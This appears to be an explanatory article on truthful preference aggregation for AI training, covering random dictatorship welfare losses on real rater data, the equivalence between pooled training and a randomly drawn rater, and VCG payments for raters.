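With squared loss, a person can gain from a small lie under the same rule. If the rule draws them, the lie adds only δ² to their loss. If it doesn't, the lie reduces both their existing error and its square by amounts proportional to δ. For a small enough lie, the reduction outweighs the increase.

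A planner can try to restore the balance by combining two independent fits, U and V, each of which passes exactly through the labels of d randomly drawn people. The rule predicts (1 − T)U + TV, where T is a random number. Setting T to 1/2 averages the fits and makes the predictions more accurate, but gives people a reason to exaggerate. Values of T below 0 or above 1 put the prediction beyond one of the fits, which punishes exaggeration but makes the predictions less accurate.

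For squared loss, these effects cancel exactly. Honesty requires the average of T(1 − T) to be 0. But the variance of the combined fit is that of a single fit multiplied by

1 − 2 × (average of T(1 − T))

This is 1 when people are honest, so combining the fits gains nothing. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that no lottery can guarantee a factor below d + 1 when people care about squared error. If people's loss is any other positive power of the error, some lottery guarantees a factor below d + 1.

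## How large is the loss on real preference data, and what would remove it?

The loss factors so far all describe constructed worst cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare a truthful rule loses on preferences drawn from people's actual choices. With 2,387 raters of AI answers, a random dictatorship lost 26 per cent of the optimal welfare, a loss factor of about 1.35.

### Four sets of choices

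In all four of their datasets, people chose between two options at a time:

- In the kidney data, people decided which of two patients should receive a transplant. Five features described each patient, such as years spent waiting and life years gained.
- In the food data, 19 people with a stake in a food charity each made 45 choices between possible recipients. The seven features included poverty and distance.
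- In the trolley problems, people chose between two groups made up of 20 types of character, from doctors to dogs.
- In the AI data, people compared answers from language models. A text encoder turned each answer into numbers, which the researchers reduced to 15 interpretable features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate reward vector to each person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry model with a penalty on long vectors. They treated the recorded pairs as the queries a model would have to answer, which let them compute any rule's welfare exactly. They compared the welfare optimum, ordinary pooled training, a random dictatorship with equal odds, and a rule that maximises welfare while keeping every rater above a chosen floor.

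| Data | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Loss factor | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 1.19 | 0.66 |
| AI answers | 26.0% | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 1.45 | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 1.72 | 0.41 |

The majority margin of a query is the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer minus the share who prefer the other.

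These losses don't grow with the number of raters. The 2,387 raters of AI answers lose less than the 19 people in the food data. Wojtowicz and colleagues also drew random groups of different sizes from each dataset, 100 per size, to check that the welfare of a random dictatorship is stable in finite samples.

The percentages depend on the zero point, which is the welfare from a coin flip on every query. We could instead set each rater's welfare under their worst attainable policy to 0. A rater's worst policy is as far below the coin flip as their best is above it, so this change adds each rater's best possible gain to the welfare of every rule. The optimal welfare at least doubles while the shortfall stays the same, so every percentage in the table falls by at least half. The loss on the trolley problems is then at most 21 per cent.

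Each query has only two answers, so on this scale flipping a coin on every query always achieves at least half the optimum. The best truthful rule therefore can't lose more than a factor of 2 on these data, however many people take part. The experiments don't test queries with many answers, where the loss can grow with k.

### Why the loss stays limited

For a random dictatorship, we can write the share of welfare it keeps as a simple formula. For each query q, let v(q) be how much more the raters value the first answer than the second, on average. Let m(q) be the share of raters who prefer the first answer minus the share who prefer the second. Relative to a coin flip, the optimum gains half of |v(q)| on each query, and a random dictatorship gains half of m(q) × v(q). So

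share of welfare kept = average of m(q) × v(q) / average of |v(q)|

The share of welfare that the random dictatorship keeps is the average margin by which raters favour the better answer, with more weight on queries where more is at stake. If 80 of 100 raters prefer the better answer, it keeps 60 per cent of the welfare at stake on that query, and if 80 prefer the worse one, it loses 60 per cent.

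On the trolley problems, the unweighted margin is 0.41, but the random dictatorship keeps 58 per cent of the welfare. On the kidney data, the margin is 0.66 and the random dictatorship keeps 84 per cent. So in all four datasets, raters agree more on the queries that matter more. The worst case for a random dictatorship requires the opposite pattern, in which a large majority with weak preferences disagrees with a few people who have strong ones.

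Wojtowicz and colleagues say the loss is limited partly because people in the kidney and food data mostly want the same features and differ in how much they care about each. However, the loss is larger on the food data than on the AI answers, even though people disagree more about which features are good in the AI answers. People can agree that food should go to poorer recipients and to nearer ones, but still split over whether to choose a poor recipient far away or a richer one nearby. The majority margin captures such splits, and the loss falls as the margin rises across all four datasets.

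They also prove a bound that ties the loss to the spread of raters' preferences. Write θ̄ for the average reward vector, x* for the average features of the optimal policy and xᵢ for those of rater i's favourite policy. The welfare lost when the lottery draws rater i is

θ̄ · (x* − xᵢ) = (θ̄ − θᵢ) · (x* − xᵢ) + θᵢ · (x* − xᵢ)

The last term is never positive, because rater i likes no policy better than their favourite. The term before it is at most the distance between θ̄ and θᵢ, multiplied by D, the largest distance between the average features of any two policies. Averaging over the raters gives

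welfare lost ≤ D × average distance of raters' vectors from θ̄

This bound doesn't depend on the number of raters, so recruiting more people with a similar spread of views leaves it unchanged. But the bound can be far too high. If all raters' vectors point the same way and differ only in length, the raters share a favourite policy and a random dictatorship loses nothing, although the average distance may be large. The bound also limits the amount of welfare lost, not the proportion. When θ̄ is close to zero because strong preferences cancel out, even a small loss can be most of the available welfare.

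### What the measurements can't settle

The fitted vectors correctly predict 88 per cent of the choices held back from fitting in the kidney data, 80 per cent in the food data and 75 per cent for AI answers, but only 60 per cent for trolley problems, where guessing would get 50. The trolley predictions are also overconfident. Their average log loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to what people chose, is 1.005, while giving each option a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69. Some of the disagreement behind the 41.8 per cent may therefore be estimation error.

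The estimates of how strongly people feel are weaker still. The Bradley–Terry model estimates strength from consistency, so someone who always picks the same kind of answer appears to care a lot. The kidney data has hundreds of choices per person, but the other three datasets have only about 45 to 70. With so few choices and a penalty on long vectors, the estimates can't show that one rater cares a thousand times more than another. The worst case requires a minority with extreme stakes, and such a minority would be hard to detect in those three datasets even if it existed.

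Like a random dictatorship, a majority vote on each query is truthful, but Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report its welfare. It would lose nothing on queries where the majority prefers the better answer, but do worse than a random dictatorship where the majority prefers the worse one. The table therefore shows the welfare loss from only one truthful rule, and the best one may lose less.

For the AI answers, the optimum, pooled training and the random dictatorship all leave some raters worse off than a coin flip would. When choices are nearly free of noise, welfare varies least between raters under the random dictatorship. The rule with a welfare floor guarantees every rater at least the chosen level, and the resulting loss of welfare comes mainly from a few raters whose floors bind. But the rule uses reported strengths of preference, so it gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

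### Pooled training as a randomly drawn rater

Ordinary pooled training may already incur the welfare loss that comes with strategyproofness. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it gives every rater the same expected reward as a rule that draws a rater at random for each query and copies that rater's label.

To see why, let p(q) be the share of labels that favour the first answer to query q, p̂(q) the trained model's probability of giving that answer, and x(q) the difference between the two answers' features. Training makes the labels as likely as possible under the model. At the best fit,

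average over queries of (p(q) − p̂(q)) × x(q) = 0

Multiplying by rater i's reward vector θᵢ gives θᵢ · x(q), which is how much more rater i values the first answer. The errors in the model's probabilities therefore cancel out in every rater's total reward.

Suppose the model has a single feature and faces two queries equally often. The two answers differ by 1 unit of the feature in the first query and by 2 units in the second. Sixty per cent of raters want more of the feature, the rest want less, and all of them label without noise. The fitted model picks the answer with more of the feature 56 per cent of the time on the first query and 62 per cent on the second. The second query matters twice as much to every rater, so the weighted average is (56 + 2 × 62) / 3 = 60 per cent. Every rater therefore does as well on average as if a randomly chosen rater had picked each answer.

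If the labels are noiseless, copying a random rater means giving the answer that rater prefers. When every query gets the same mix of raters, this has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship, so raters can do no better than to answer honestly, and the losses in the table also apply to pooled training.

With noisy labels, the rule copies the noise too, so raters can again benefit from exaggerating. If one of five raters exaggerates as much as rater 1 did in the opening example, the model becomes about 2.3 percentage points more likely to give that rater's preferred answer.

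### Why other learners are still open to manipulation

This result is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' proofs that two other learners can be manipulated. Those learners estimate how strongly each rater feels and then add up or compare the estimates, so raters can benefit from exaggerating.

Pooled training also becomes manipulable if the developer deploys only the top-scoring answer. Suppose five raters compare every pair of four answers without noise. Three rank them a > b > c > d, one ranks them b > a > c > d, and one ranks them b > c > d > a. One of the first three considers reporting a > c > d > b instead.

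| Comparisons won, out of 30 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| One rater moves b to last place | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

The fitted rewards rank the answers by these wins, as the Borda count does. A model that always gives the top-scoring answer therefore switches from b to a, the liar's favourite.

Now suppose the model is given a random pair of answers each time and picks one using its fitted probabilities. It then gives each answer as often as that answer won in the labels. The lie leaves a's chance at 11 in 30 but moves 2 in 30 from b to c and d, both of which the liar likes less than b. So the lie that helps the liar under the top-scoring rule hurts them when the model samples its answers.

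Real models may fall between these cases. Halpern and colleagues note that the later stage of training can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability. They add that the harder a developer pushes a model towards high rewards, the closer it comes to giving only the top answer.

The equivalence also depends on queries with two answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that no learner can reproduce a random dictatorship over many answers from pooled comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. A random dictatorship never picks b. If the two halves instead rank them b, a, c and c, a, b, it picks b half the time. Every comparison splits evenly in both cases, so the learner can't determine from the pooled data which lottery to use.

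### Charging raters for their effect on others

Payments can make the welfare optimum itself truthful. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. The learner picks the policy with the highest total reported reward, then charges each rater for what their presence costs everyone else:

charge for rater i = highest total the others could get without i − total the others get under the chosen policy

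The averaging learner from the opening example had to choose between answer a, worth 1/2 to both raters, and answer b, worth 3/4 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. Without payments, rater 1 could get b by exaggerating. With them, the lie costs more than it gains:

| Rater 1's report | Answer | Rater 1's reward | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Exaggerated | b | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

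If both raters are honest, rater 2 pays 1/4, because without rater 2, b would win and rater 1 would get 3/4 instead of 1/2. Rater 2 still gains 1/4 after the payment, and would get nothing if b won.

The method works for any number of raters. A rater's net gain is their own true reward plus the others' reported total, minus an amount they can't influence. So each rater wants the learner to maximise the sum of their true reward and everyone else's reports, and an honest report makes it do that. The scale argument no longer applies, because a rater who reports stronger preferences may get a better policy but also face a larger charge.

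In the earlier example where 70 raters have a value of −0.1 for a feature and 30 have a value of 1, this learner raises the feature, as it should, while the median learner lowers it. Nobody pays, because no single rater changes the outcome. But VCG removes only the incentive to lie alone. If two of the 70 agreed to report −30 each, the learner would lower the feature, and neither would pay, because removing either report alone would not change the outcome.

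The mechanism also has to measure rewards and charges in the same unit. It treats raters who will pay more for a change as wanting it more, so a rich rater can outweigh a poor one who cares just as much.

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply VCG to groups that share one model and its training costs, such as hospitals in the same city. Training maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group that values every answer above zero, but not all equally, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report. Requiring rewards to be on a common scale does not prevent this. Sun and colleagues extend the VCG charges to cover the penalty, which makes honesty a best choice.

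### Learning the charges from comparisons

VCG normally needs everyone's exact values. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from comparisons instead. A planner divides a task, such as cutting electricity use at busy times, among N people and tries to keep their total cost low. It asks each person K questions about which of two allocations they prefer, estimates their costs from the answers, then uses the estimates to pick an allocation and set payments.

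With high probability, three guarantees hold up to an error ε, which shrinks in proportion to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors:

- No one gains more than ε by giving false labels, even labels that fit no reward vector.
- An honest participant loses at most ε by taking part.
- If everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about N × ε.

The average loss per person approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The guarantees assume that each person's cost is linear in known features, that honest labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level, and that people value money in the same units as their costs.

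The second guarantee requires a correction to the printed payment formula, which compares the chosen allocation with the cheapest one for the other participants. That allocation may give person i the whole task, in which case person i would have to pay to take part. Comparing only with allocations in which person i does nothing fixes this, and honesty remains a best choice because person i's report still doesn't affect that part of the formula.

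Landolt and colleagues tested four ways of misstating costs in a simulated electricity market with 1,000 questions per person. The largest gain from misstating them was 0.22 when the planner paid people the costs they reported, and 0.03 with VCG payments. The costs were synthetic, and nobody has shown that real participants would respond to the payments as the theory predicts.

### Why developers seldom charge raters

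The hospitals in Sun and colleagues' setting are customers, so billing them is natural, but most raters are workers whom the developer pays. A developer could offer raters a fixed wage and deduct the VCG charge. This would preserve their incentive to report honestly, because the wage doesn't depend on the report, but the deductions would fall on raters whose honest opinions changed the outcome. A wage high enough to cover every possible deduction could be expensive, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments need not balance the planner's budget.

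The charges also require a lot of computation. The developer has to find the best policy for all raters, then the best policy with each rater left out in turn. For 2,387 raters, that could mean 2,388 optimisations, which is easy in a linear model but not if each one requires training a language model.

In some settings, charging people would be wrong or illegal. *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) quotes the economists Schummer and Vohra, who give political decisions and organ donation as examples. Raters here make similar decisions, since one of the four datasets concerns who should receive a kidney and many disputes over AI answers are political.

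Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, avoid payments for each query because they are costly to run on a mobile platform. They instead reward accuracy by giving more weight to workers whose past reports turned out to be correct. This works for questions such as whether a road is congested, which traffic sensors can settle later. It can't help when raters want different things and there is no correct answer to check.

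Another way to avoid the loss is to require only approximate truthfulness. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median learner does this, but it requires the available policies to form a box. Raters can gain a little by lying, though less as they label more pairs. Kim and colleagues instead cap the probability that a group can secure for its favourite answer by lying, with a lower cap for smaller groups.
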